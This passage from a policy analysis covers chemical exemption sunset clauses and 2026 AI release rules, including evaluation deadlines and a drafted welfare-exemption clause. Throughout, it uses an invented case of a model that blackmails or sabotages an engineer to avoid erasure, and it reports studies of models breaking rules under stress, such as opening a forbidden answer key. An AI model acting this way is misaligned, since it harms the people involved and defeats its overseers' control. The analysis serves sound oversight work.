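| As late as for lead in aluminium | About 70 months | €5.8 million |

The savings are hypothetical, but the times follow from the directive and the dates above. An AI developer could gain in the same way if a welfare exemption stayed in force while a regulator considered renewing it.

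When an exemption caps total use, regulators can renew it for a smaller amount. The countries in the Montreal Protocol could approve Canada's application for 2025 and still cut its allowance by 26%. RoHS limits the percentage of lead in an alloy but not how much of the alloy manufacturers use, so total use could grow while an exemption is under review.

An applicant should also have to prove its case afresh at each renewal, and lose the exemption if it doesn't. RoHS puts the burden of proof on industry, but applicants have faced few consequences for failing to provide evidence. Experts from EU member states complained that companies had provided too little information about lead in steel, aluminium and copper, and argued that the Commission should refuse exemptions to applicants who did not substantiate their claims. The Commission instead granted several short renewals and warned that it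 would have to consider refusing next time. It had some reason for caution, since it thought that suddenly ending the exemption for machined steel would do more harm than good. But it also noted that industry had made barely any progress on replacing lead in that steel since 2015. Unlike Decision IX/6, the RoHS directive does not make research into alternatives a condition of renewal.

Long delays weaken the burden of proof further. The Commission tells companies that they normally do not need to reapply while an overdue exemption is under review, so a company can keep relying on an application from early 2020 even though better substitutes may have appeared since.

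An outside reviewer helps because the people who use a substance know most about it and have the most to gain from calling it irreplaceable. The methyl bromide committee can compare a grower's claims with practice in other countries, and its members must disclose their interests. RoHS also uses outside consultants, and they seem to have done their job. But the exemption for lead in aluminium could not end until the Commission acted on their findings, which took three and a half years after the first study.

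Even with all four features, a sunset clause may take a long time to end an exemption. The Montreal Protocol's *Decision Ex.II/1* describes critical-use exemptions as "limited, temporary derogations," yet countries renewed some for two decades. Each exemption expired after a year, but the treaty set no final date for the program, which ended only when the last applicant stopped applying. That is defensible if the applicants had no alternative, and the yearly review at least gave outsiders a chance to check whether they did.

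### Products with no replacement

Opponents of hard end dates argue that these deadlines can force useful products off the market before replacements exist. The Congressional Research Service's *Methyl Bromide and Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* reports that chemical companies did not expect to find effective substitutes for every use in the near term. Farmers feared having to use less effective, more expensive treatments. A deadline does not guarantee a substitute, and companies that have worked hard to find one would suffer along with those that have not tried.

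A deadline can also push people toward a bad substitute. Sulfuryl fluoride, which has replaced methyl bromide in some uses, warms the climate 4,480 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Some insects that attack stored grain have developed resistance to phosphine, another substitute. In electronics, redesigning and retesting a monitoring instrument takes time, and a rushed change could make it less reliable.

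These are good reasons to allow renewals, and the critical-use exemption allowed them. Its criteria included whether alternatives were affordable and acceptable for health and the environment, and the Canadian nursery kept its exemption for as long as it could justify it. Under the Montreal Protocol's *Decision IX/7*, a country can also use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency simply by notifying the treaty's secretariat, and experts review the use afterwards. The 20-tonne limit is seven times the nursery's last yearly allowance.

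The objection is stronger when the regulator causes the delay. A manufacturer that applied on time with good evidence should not lose its product because officials were slow. But the law could protect the manufacturer without letting the exemption run indefinitely. It could require earlier applications, since 18 months is too short for a review that takes up to 24. It could also allow a single extension of, say, six months if the regulator misses its deadline, after which the exemption would end unless renewed. Some worthy products might still leave the market temporarily, so this would work only if the regulator had enough staff to decide most cases on time.

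Keeping the exemption narrow also helps. Gas valves were the only use of leaded aluminium in household appliances and similar equipment that still lacked a reliable substitute, and the Commission expected one by the end of 2024. The Commission could have renewed the exemption for gas valves alone, but it gave the extra years to every manufacturer covered by the old exemption.

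## AI release rules and what they say about unfinished evaluations

Most rules for advanced AI models in late 2026 allow a developer to release a model even if a safety evaluation is missing. The European Union comes closest to making release depend on completed evaluations. American state laws mainly require developers to publish what they did, and the leading proposals for a federal law differ on what should happen when an evaluation runs late.

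### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing (much the same as red-teaming). The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other independent experts drafted. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

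A company that signs the safety chapter promises to finish a full risk assessment, including evaluations of the model, before it puts the model on the market, and to go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. The company must also send a report to the EU's AI Office by the release date. If it acts in good faith and supplies an interim report, it can send the full version up to 15 business days late, but it must still finish the evaluations before release.

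The Code therefore sets a condition for release, but the developer judges whether it has been met and has some choice about which evaluations to run. The company in the opening example could replace the blackmail test with a gentler one, argue that the replacement was good enough, and release the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree. This is much like REACH, where a company files its argument first and officials may check it later. The Commission has stronger powers than ECHA, though. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order them to withdraw a model.

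The Code also requires evaluations by qualified outsiders, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The developer must show that the new model does no better on relevant benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and that the developer knows of no difference that would increase the risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that developers can also be exempt from publishing summaries of safety documents for such models.

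This is a kind of read-across, and it makes sense for a slightly smaller version of a model that outsiders have already tested. It is less convincing for behavior under pressure, because two models can get the same scores on biology and coding questions even if only one resorts to blackmail when threatened with erasure. A developer that hasn't run the blackmail test on the new model can truthfully report that it knows of no difference between the two.

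The second exception applies if the developer looks for a qualified outside evaluator and can't find one. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. A welfare limit could make this exception easier to use, because some evaluators might turn down the work if having to follow the developer's rules against distressing the model kept them from doing it properly.

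The Code gives developers no right to skip an evaluation for the model's sake. Its closest reference to model welfare is a mention of non-human welfare, which probably means animals, in a list of further risks to consider.

### Article 46 of the AI Act

Article 46 of the AI Act deals more directly with unfinished assessments. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than general-purpose models. These systems normally need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before anyone may sell or use them.

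Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets a national authority allow a system into use before its assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons of public security, people's life and health, the environment, or important industrial and infrastructure assets. The authority must itself conclude that the system meets the Act's main requirements. The permission is temporary, and the assessment must be finished without undue delay. In an emergency, the police or civil protection services may start using a system first and apply for permission afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system at once and discard everything it produced.

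Article 46 allows a deferral, but on much stricter terms than the FDA's deferrals for pediatric studies. An official must give permission before the system goes into use, except in emergencies, and the permission is temporary. All the permitted grounds are reasons for needing the system now, so a developer could not use Article 46 merely because it thought an assessment was cruel.

Article 46 has little practical effect for now, because there is hardly anything to be excused from until the main duties begin. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for systems built into products such as machinery. The postponement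 covers the first three sections of the relevant chapter, and Article 46 is in the fifth, so the article itself seems to have applied since August 2, 2026, as originally scheduled.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of them requires developers to complete a particular evaluation before releasing a model.

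SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarizing the assessments it carried out under the framework, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. The developer can publish the report with the model, so nobody outside the company has to see it first.

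If the company in the opening example had promised the blackmail test in its framework, dropping the test would break that promise, and California could fine the company up to $1 million. Using the invented figures from earlier, the maximum fine would reduce the company's gain from skipping the test from $28 million to $27 million.

The company could avoid even the fine by changing its framework. SB 53 allows this if the developer publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. On Friday, managers could add an exception for tests that staff consider cruel, then release the model on Monday and explain the change nearly a month later.

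The law also covers only catastrophic risks, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Extortion by an AI model counts if it could cause harm on that scale. Blackmailing one engineer to avoid being erased would not count, although a developer might reasonably treat it as a warning of something worse.

Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards. If a company's framework allowed it to skip cruel tests, an auditor could find that it had skipped one and still complied. Industry groups argued that even this requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors or settled methods, but OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

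New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Negotiations with the governor removed both that ban and an audit requirement. *Solving The RAISE Act Like a (fictional) New York Detective* points out that the final version requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to use any.

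Disclosure still has some value. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Requiring developers to publish their evidence helps lawmakers write better rules later. Publication can also reveal that a test is missing, especially if the developer reported that test for its previous model. But people learn of the omission only when the new model is already available.

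### Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests some models before release, but developers take part voluntarily. The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI in early June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the order as focused on voluntary preclearance.

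By July, officials were writing standards, timelines and procedures for testing the cyber abilities of the most capable models. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, reports that they hoped to finish by early August and were already testing models. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, complained that the process needed to be more consistent. Companies have reasons to cooperate, since the government is a large customer and can cause them trouble in other ways. But the review is voluntary, so developers do not have to wait for the results before releasing a model.

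Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers, and no British law makes a model's release depend on the results. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement, including independent checks, to keep humans in control of AI. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so Britain probably won't legally require test results before release any time soon.

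### OpenAI's deadline rule

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, proposes a federal law that would make CAISI's evaluations compulsory for the most capable models before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It could recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

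A release condition requires only a completed evaluation, so OpenAI's proposal would qualify, even without a power to block release, if it didn't make an exception for missed deadlines. The law would set a deadline for each evaluation, and if CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints," the developer could release the model "without penalty."

Before 2016, the same kind of default let unreviewed chemicals onto the American market when regulators missed a deadline. Khan objects that the rule would constrain developers least when CAISI had the least capacity. Congress would be creating "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission," which is the reverse of the usual precautionary approach.

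CAISI could miss deadlines even if it had enough staff for the year as a whole. Suppose it can evaluate two models at a time, each evaluation takes 30 days, and the deadline is 60 days. It could then evaluate 24 models a year, more than the 20 it would receive if five developers each released four. But it can finish only four evaluations in any 60 days, so if all five developers submit a model in the same week, one model goes on sale without an evaluation. A developer that expected a bad result would have a reason to submit in a busy week and hope to be last in line.

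It is unclear whether the rule would also let a developer release its model if an argument over the blackmail test used up the time. The proposal lists shortages on CAISI's side, but "other constraints" is vague enough to include a dispute. It might also include a refusal by CAISI's own staff to run a test they thought cruel, in which case the developer could still release the model to the public.

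OpenAI favors this approach partly because it thinks CAISI will need time to develop, so the compulsory evaluations would not begin until CAISI was ready. It also fears that slow reviews would discourage iterative deployment, which means releasing models in stages and learning from how people use them. It prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper." Lehane adds that people who defend computer networks need the newest models quickly to stay ahead of attackers.

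These are good arguments for a deadline and for funding CAISI properly, but weaker ones for releasing the model when the deadline passes. The developer could give network defenders early access while the rest of the public waited. A phased start also wouldn't prevent later trouble, because an agency ready in 2028 might lose half its staff in 2029.

Khan accepts that there is a legitimate reason not to let one government office block a company from selling its product. But disclosure and liability, which would remain under OpenAI's plan, come too late for the worst risks, since a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe. Khan suggests either funding CAISI well enough to keep up or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. In the example above, a 30-day extension would be enough for the fifth model. If CAISI were permanently short of staff, however, Congress would still have to decide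 what happens when the extension runs out.

Money is likely to be a problem. Khan estimates that a House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. Running the tests is fairly cheap, but the people who can design them can earn far more in industry, and secure facilities for classified work are expensive. But there are only about five leading American developers, so Khan thinks government evaluation might be quicker than creating a new profession of private assessors.

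OpenAI recommends a stricter rule for the government's own use: federal agencies should ban AI systems from their computers unless the systems have undergone a recognized safety evaluation. A model that CAISI had not finished evaluating could therefore be available to the public but not to federal agencies, unless another recognized evaluator had tested it. Agencies hold sensitive data, and any buyer may set its own terms. But if an unevaluated model is too risky for federal employees to use at work, it is hard to see why a missed deadline should make it acceptable for everyone else.

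### Anthropic's list of violations

Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which treats unfinished evaluations very differently. Developers would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to regularly hire at least one independent evaluator to examine the models and publish a review of the developer's risk report. These duties would apply to developers that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

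Anthropic recommends fines for failing to conduct required evaluations, whatever else a government decides. It then describes a further option, in which an agency looks for any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or independent evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
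- The risk assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

The agency could fine the developer or bar it from deploying further models until it had corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could require the developer to restrict models already in use.

The third violation is almost the reverse of OpenAI's deadline rule. If time runs out before the evaluator has finished, OpenAI would let the developer go ahead, while Anthropic's option would hold the developer responsible. The developer would therefore gain nothing by submitting a model late, quarreling over access, or setting a welfare limit that kept evaluators from running a necessary test. Anthropic bans cruelty to its models, and it could itself be in violation if it ever used that ban to stop outside evaluators from running such a test.

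But the main penalty for releasing a model without a full evaluation falls on the developer's next model. Independent evaluations would also happen regularly rather than at each launch. Suppose the company in the opening example skips the blackmail test, releases its model, and plans another release in four months. It can correct the violation by running the test shortly before the second launch. The public will have used a model not tested for blackmail for four months, as it would under an ordinary deferral.

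On the earlier figures, this would still be profitable. The company would earn $100 million from the first model and pay $2 million for the late test, leaving $98 million, compared with an expected $72 million if it tested on time. A fine would have to exceed the $26 million difference to remove the advantage. Anthropic proposes fines that grow with a company's worldwide revenue, and these could easily be large enough. A 1% fine on a company with $5 billion in revenue would be $50 million.

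Anthropic offers this system as one possibility and acknowledges "much room for debate" about how to stop dangerous releases without giving an agency too much power. Under its suggested safeguards, the agency might have to go to court for every penalty, except temporary measures when a catastrophe is imminent. The agency might be allowed to act only on the four listed violations, not on its own opinion of the risk. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could ask a court for a quick review.

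Limiting the agency to listed violations would suit a release condition well. A judge may struggle to decide whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but can usually tell whether a required evaluation took place. It is harder to judge whether an evaluator had enough time, so that violation would probably cause more disputes than a missed evaluation.

Anthropic also worries about "evaluator shopping," in which companies choose the least demanding evaluator. It proposes that agencies rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones at random. This would also prevent a developer from picking an evaluator whose ethical objections ruled out an inconvenient test.

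### Massachusetts and its 120-day cycle

Massachusetts may be the first state to require independent evaluations of the models themselves. The provision is in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment to an economic development bill, and it closely follows parts of Anthropic's framework. A large developer would have to hire outsiders to evaluate its models for each type of catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days. The evaluators would publish their findings, and the developer could not make their pay depend on the results.

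The evaluations would run on a fixed schedule that is not tied to the developer's releases. A model released the day after one evaluation could be available for almost four months before the next. The evaluators would then have up to 30 days after delivering their report to publish it. A short cycle improves on the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but it does not stop a developer from releasing an untested model.

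The provision is stronger on access. It would entitle evaluators to all the materials they reasonably needed, including the developer's most capable models. The developer could impose reasonable security rules to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. That list doesn't include the model's welfare, so a developer would have trouble using this clause to stop evaluators from running a harsh test.

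It is less clear whether the Massachusetts bill would penalize a missing evaluation. Under its main text, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties apply to missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework, but the text does not expressly mention a missing evaluation. The attorney general might argue that a developer without an evaluation had also failed to publish the required link to the evaluator's report.

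The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with other large companies over the proposal. OpenAI has warned that it would cause confusion (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Lehane had argued in July that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who have access to classified systems. This objection is weaker because federal evaluations are not yet compulsory.

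The Massachusetts Senate passed its version of the bill on July 24, but the House version contains no AI provisions. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that negotiators from the two chambers were still discussing the bill in early December. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass an agreed version by January 5, 2027.

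### Bills and drafts in Washington

Congress could also stop states from adopting release conditions. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft in June 2026 that would have barred states from requiring tests before release. Without a federal requirement to replace state requirements, the draft would have ruled out release conditions altogether.

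The two representatives followed it in July with the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says it would require an annual independent audit, as well as a transparency report before or when a developer releases a model. The Illinois law has similar requirements and the same weakness, since an annual audit may come months after a model's release.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a stronger proposal, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before sale. Developers that released a model without taking part would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. In the opening example, the penalties would cancel the $28 million gain from skipping the test within four weeks of release.

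A separate group of senators was negotiating another bill in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the tests.

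Much would depend on the definition of "unsafe." If the government had to show that a model was dangerous before blocking it, a missing evaluation would help the developer, because the government would have less evidence. The EPA had this problem when it needed signs of danger before it could demand tests of a new chemical. If a model counted as unsafe until the developer completed the required evaluations, the same power to block would make release depend on completing them.

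Among the American proposals, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill published on December 4, 2026, sets the clearest condition for release. It is a proposal for Congress from a group that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. According to its summary, the bill would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed the AI systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous systems. Whether it would work depends partly on what counts as completed testing.

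### Internal use and open weights

A developer's own staff may use a model for months before the public can. During that time the model might write the company's code or help build its successor, and someone might steal the model. A developer that refused to run the blackmail test and withheld the model from the public would satisfy an ordinary release condition, but it could still give the untested model access to its entire internal network.

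Most of the rules address internal use through reports. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the House draft and the other state laws have similar provisions. Massachusetts and Anthropic would also include some internal models in published risk reports, mainly those more capable or riskier than the publicly available ones. OpenAI would have certified assessors periodically examine internal models, but would require CAISI evaluation only before public release. Under the EU's AI Act, purely internal use generally does not count as putting a model on the market, unless the company needs the model to provide a product or service to others or the use affects people's rights.

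The Future of Life Institute's bill seems to go further, since it would require testing before a system is used as well as before it is deployed. That would close the gap, but the bill needs an exception for the tests themselves, because nobody can evaluate a model without running it.

The main rules generally cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. The AI Act relaxes some duties for open-source models, but not for the most capable ones. In Massachusetts, "deploying" a model would include letting others copy or modify it, and California uses much the same definition. OpenAI and Anthropic propose duties for developers that make no separate provision for open weights.

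Many of these rules rely on correcting mistakes after release, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of a model, so an evaluation 120 days later may reveal a danger that nobody can remove. Khan also points out that developers can't observe accidents involving copies on other people's machines, so incident reporting largely fails too. OpenAI's deadline rule would be especially risky for downloadable models, because a single missed deadline could permanently release an unevaluated model.

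### What silence about welfare allows

None of the laws and detailed proposals described here lets a developer skip an evaluation to protect the model's welfare. Apart from the EU Code's passing mention of non-human welfare, they don't discuss model welfare at all. The Senate negotiators' draft has no public text, and the Future of Life Institute's summary doesn't mention model welfare.

The effect of this silence depends on who chooses the tests. If an outside body chooses them, as CAISI would under OpenAI's plan, a developer has no legal ground to refuse a harsh one. If the developer chooses them, as in California and to a large extent under the EU Code, it can leave the harsh test out of its plan and needs no exemption. A regulator reading the plan might not realize that welfare was a factor.

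The table shows how each rule or proposal treats a missing evaluation. The first five rows cover the rules as of late 2026, and the rest cover proposals.

| Rule or proposal | May the developer release the model if a required evaluation is missing? | Internal use | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No, but there are two exceptions for outside evaluations | Mostly outside the AI Act | Covered |
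| Article 46 of the AI Act | Temporarily, with official permission on listed grounds | Covered for high-risk systems | Covered for high-risk systems |
| California, New York and Illinois | Yes, though it may be fined for breaking its own framework | Reports to the state | Covered |
| US voluntary review | Yes | No binding rule | No binding rule |
| Britain | Yes | No binding rule | No binding rule |
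| OpenAI | Only if CAISI misses its deadline | Periodic assessments | No separate rule |
| Anthropic | Yes, but it risks fines and a ban on its next model | Some models in risk reports | No separate rule |
| Massachusetts Senate | Yes | Some models in risk reports | Covered |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Undecided | Unknown | Unknown |
| Future of Life Institute | No | Apparently covered | Not specified in the summary |

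## Drafting a welfare exemption that cannot release an untested model

If a developer thinks a required test is cruel, a written welfare exemption could let the developer answer the same safety question in a less harmful way. But it is hard to write an exemption that the developer can't use to release an untested model.

The clause below is an illustration written for this reference, and no legislature or company has proposed it. "The Office" stands for whatever public body supervises the evaluations. The clause assumes that the Office decides which safety questions a model's evaluation must cover, because a developer that chose them could omit the awkward ones.

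1. A developer may not release a model until it has answered every safety question that the Office requires. An exemption does not count as an answer.
2. The Office may excuse a developer from a named test procedure if credible evidence, beyond the model's own statements, suggests that the procedure could harm the model. It may not excuse the developer from the question that the procedure was meant to answer.
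3. The developer must offer substitute evidence on the same question and state how strong that evidence will be. The Office may accept it only if it is as strong as the Office required of the original procedure.
4. An official with no stake in the release decides, after hearing from the developer, an independent evaluator and a person appointed to speak for the model. If the Office is late, a court may set it a deadline, but the model stays unreleased until the Office decides.
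5. The Office publishes the application, its decision and its reasons. It may leave out only details that would spoil the test or help someone misuse the model.
6. Each year the Office picks at least half of its exemptions at random and has an outside evaluator check the substitute evidence. If the evidence proves inadequate, the developer must withdraw the model until it has answered the question.
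7. An exemption ends after 12 months, even if an application to renew it is pending. The developer must then run the original procedure, hold a new exemption or withdraw the model. No exemption covers a model whose weights the developer publishes.

### What each part is for

The bar on release follows the American rule, in place since 2016, that keeps a new industrial chemical off the market while questions about its safety remain unanswered. A developer that can't find a good enough substitute for the test must still either run the test or withhold the model.

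The exemption excuses a developer from a particular test procedure, but the developer must still answer the safety question by other means. The FDA's Animal Rule similarly changes the kind of evidence a drug company must supply but still requires it to show that the drug works. The law should specify the questions to be answered, because a company can complete its tests without learning whether its product is safe. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, recounts how an American company in 1937 checked a new liquid medicine for flavor, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 633 crates of it. None of those tests could reveal that the medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died.

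A developer needs some evidence that the procedure could harm the model, and the model's complaints alone are too easy to produce by training. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, suggest checking whether what an AI agent says about itself guides its choices. If an agent says it likes chocolate but picks something else when offered several foods, its stated preference isn't guiding its choice. They also propose removing a commitment from the agent's memory to see whether its later decisions change. But they expect many current agents with memory to pass the basic versions of their tests, so this requirement would exclude few applicants. Because an exemption doesn't release the model, the Office can be lenient about whether a model might suffer if it is strict about the substitute evidence.

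The developer has to state the strength of that evidence in advance because companies using read-across under REACH sold chemicals for years on weak comparisons that nobody had assessed. An outside official decides because American food companies have easily found experts who agree that their products qualify for an exemption. The Office must publish its reasons because the FDA has extended deadlines for pediatric studies based on explanations too vague for anyone to judge.

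The Office must audit exemptions often to deter developers from submitting weak evidence. In the invented example from the start, a developer that tests honestly can expect to earn $72 million. Suppose that another developer gets weak evidence past the Office, and that an audit would always expose it halfway through the model's commercial life. The developer would then lose half of its $100 million in revenue and another $30 million on broken contracts and idle staff. If the Office audited 20% of exemptions, the minimum share that REACH now sets for checking dossiers, the developer would still earn $84 million on average. At 50% it would earn $60 million, less than it would by testing honestly. The two strategies earn the same when the Office audits 35% of exemptions. Because there are only a handful of large developers, auditing half of the exemptions should not take many people.

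*Certified Safe* describes a useful method from aviation, in which the regulator repeats a representative sample of the manufacturer's tests. It suggests that an AI regulator keep its choice of tests secret, so the developer can't prepare only for those.

The exemption's end date is modeled on the critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide, which lapsed every year unless the parties to the Montreal Protocol renewed them. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights has to run the original test, because neither the end date nor the audits would work once people had downloaded the weights.

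### A week of simulated threats

In this invented case, the Office tests whether a model will try to harm people when someone threatens it. The standard procedure takes a week and consists of 3,000 runs. In each run, the model works for an imaginary firm, has its work rejected several times, and learns that an engineer will erase it that night. It then gets a chance to stop the engineer by blackmail or sabotage. To pass, the model must not try either in any run. The developer objects that the week would be cruel and offers to do 300 runs instead.

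The loss from that change is easy to calculate. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of runs, its chance of completing *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* clean runs an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a model failing once in 200 runs passes |
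|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Less than one in a million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 22% |
| 100 | 3% | 61% |

Cutting 3,000 runs to 300 raises the upper bound on the rate of blackmail or sabotage from 0.1% to 1%. If users put the released model under this kind of pressure 100,000 times a year, that is the difference between up to 100 attempts and up to 1,000. The Office asked for the 0.1% bound, so it should refuse a test that supports only the 1% bound.

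But the developer could spare the model some distress without weakening the evidence, because the formula works only if the runs are independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the model always does the same thing in the same scenario. The evaluator has learned no more than 30 runs would have shown, and the upper bound is about 10%. Running 300 different scenarios once each would give better evidence with a tenth of the distress, so an exemption from pointless repetition would be easy to grant.

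The developer can also stop at the first failure, because a model must succeed in every run to pass. A model that fails once in 100 runs would go through about 100 of them on average before the test ended. Only a model that behaves well has to go through the whole week, which is hard on the model but unavoidable if the public wants that much assurance. The standard is also demanding because even a model that fails only once in 10,000 runs would have about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in the 3,000 runs.

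### What the other substitutes would miss

The developer might keep all 3,000 runs and make the scenarios milder, perhaps by leaving out the rejected work and the threat of erasure. This would show only how the model behaves when little is going wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 27B, when it had the chance to misbehave, did so in 49% of runs after seven neutral replies and in 65% after seven rejections. Almost all of the increase came from the model opening an answer key it had been told not to read.

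An evaluator also can't account for stress by adjusting the result of a mild scenario by a standard amount. In the same experiments, rejection made the model no worse at correcting arithmetic errors, so stress changed some kinds of behavior and not others. Nobody can tell in advance whether stress will affect blackmail. Mild scenarios would still be useful as a first stage. If the model resorts to blackmail when merely inconvenienced, the developer can skip the scenarios that threaten it.

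Results from a closely related model have a different weakness, which is that the new model may not behave the same way. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* compared several Anthropic models in a virtual building where they could earn coins by entering rooms. Claude Sonnet 3.7 spent nearly all its time collecting coins. Claude Opus 4 identified the same option in several runs but expressed misgivings, and once it forbade itself to enter any more rooms. The two Claude 4 models in the study behaved alike, so a close relative is better evidence than a distant one. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that a new model reacts to threats differently from its relative, more runs on the relative cannot reduce that chance.

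Testing a related model instead may not prevent suffering, because that model may be able to suffer too. A smaller and simpler model may be less likely to suffer, but it is also less likely to behave like the one the developer wants to release. The FDA's Animal Rule involves the same tradeoff, because some of the similarities that make monkeys useful stand-ins for people also make experiments on them troubling.

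Studying the model's internal activity is less kind than it may look, because a detector has to take its readings while the model is under threat. Otherwise it will show only how the model reacts to ordinary work. The readings are also imprecise. Jhaveri and colleagues trained detectors for signs of frustration and desperation and found that the readings helped modestly to predict misbehavior. When either reading rose by one standard deviation, the odds of misbehavior went up by about 31%, enough to turn an even chance into one of about 57%. A detector that imprecise can't establish that a model will commit blackmail less than once in 1,000 runs.

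Researchers can instead produce the state directly by altering the model's internal activity. Jhaveri and colleagues cite an experiment in which pushing a model toward desperation raised its rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. The result is informative, but a developer that objects to threatening its model has little reason to prefer making it desperate by other means. The result also may not apply to real threats. When Jhaveri and colleagues pushed Gemma toward desperation, misbehavior fell slightly, although their push was small.

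Combining the substitutes would help only if they had different gaps. Three hundred harsh runs, 3,000 mild ones and a clean record from an older model still leave the Office without good evidence on whether this model resorts to blackmail once in 500 harsh runs. The Office could reasonably accept up to 3,000 varied harsh runs instead of the standard week. Each run would end as soon as the model had made its choice, and the whole test would end at the first failure. The model would still go through something unpleasant, but only as much as the test needs.

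The developer could also change what it plans to release. *Certified Safe* would let a company that can't meet a requirement change the conditions of use instead of the model. Here, the developer might release a version that can't send messages or change files without a person's approval. The Office could then accept weaker evidence about blackmail and sabotage, because the model would have fewer ways to commit them. It would still need to ask whether the model might manipulate the people who approve its actions.

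### How a court might weigh a gentler test

A developer whose application was refused could appeal, and a judge would have to decide whether the Office should have accepted something less harmful. Courts already make this kind of judgment about people. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, examine how American law might treat a future AI that counted as a person with rights. They do not think any current system qualifies, and they note that several American states have passed or proposed laws denying AI systems legal personhood. But even if the model has no rights, their reasoning shows how a judge could compare two ways of protecting the public.

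When rights conflict, courts ask whether a restriction serves a legitimate aim and is the least restrictive adequate means. Under this test, a healthy person who may be infectious can be quarantined temporarily, but the authorities should not lock someone up for a year if two weeks at home would be enough. Alexander and Simon apply the same test to a dangerous AI. They conclude that the law would usually allow people to switch the AI off and save its data, but that deleting the AI would be much harder to justify.

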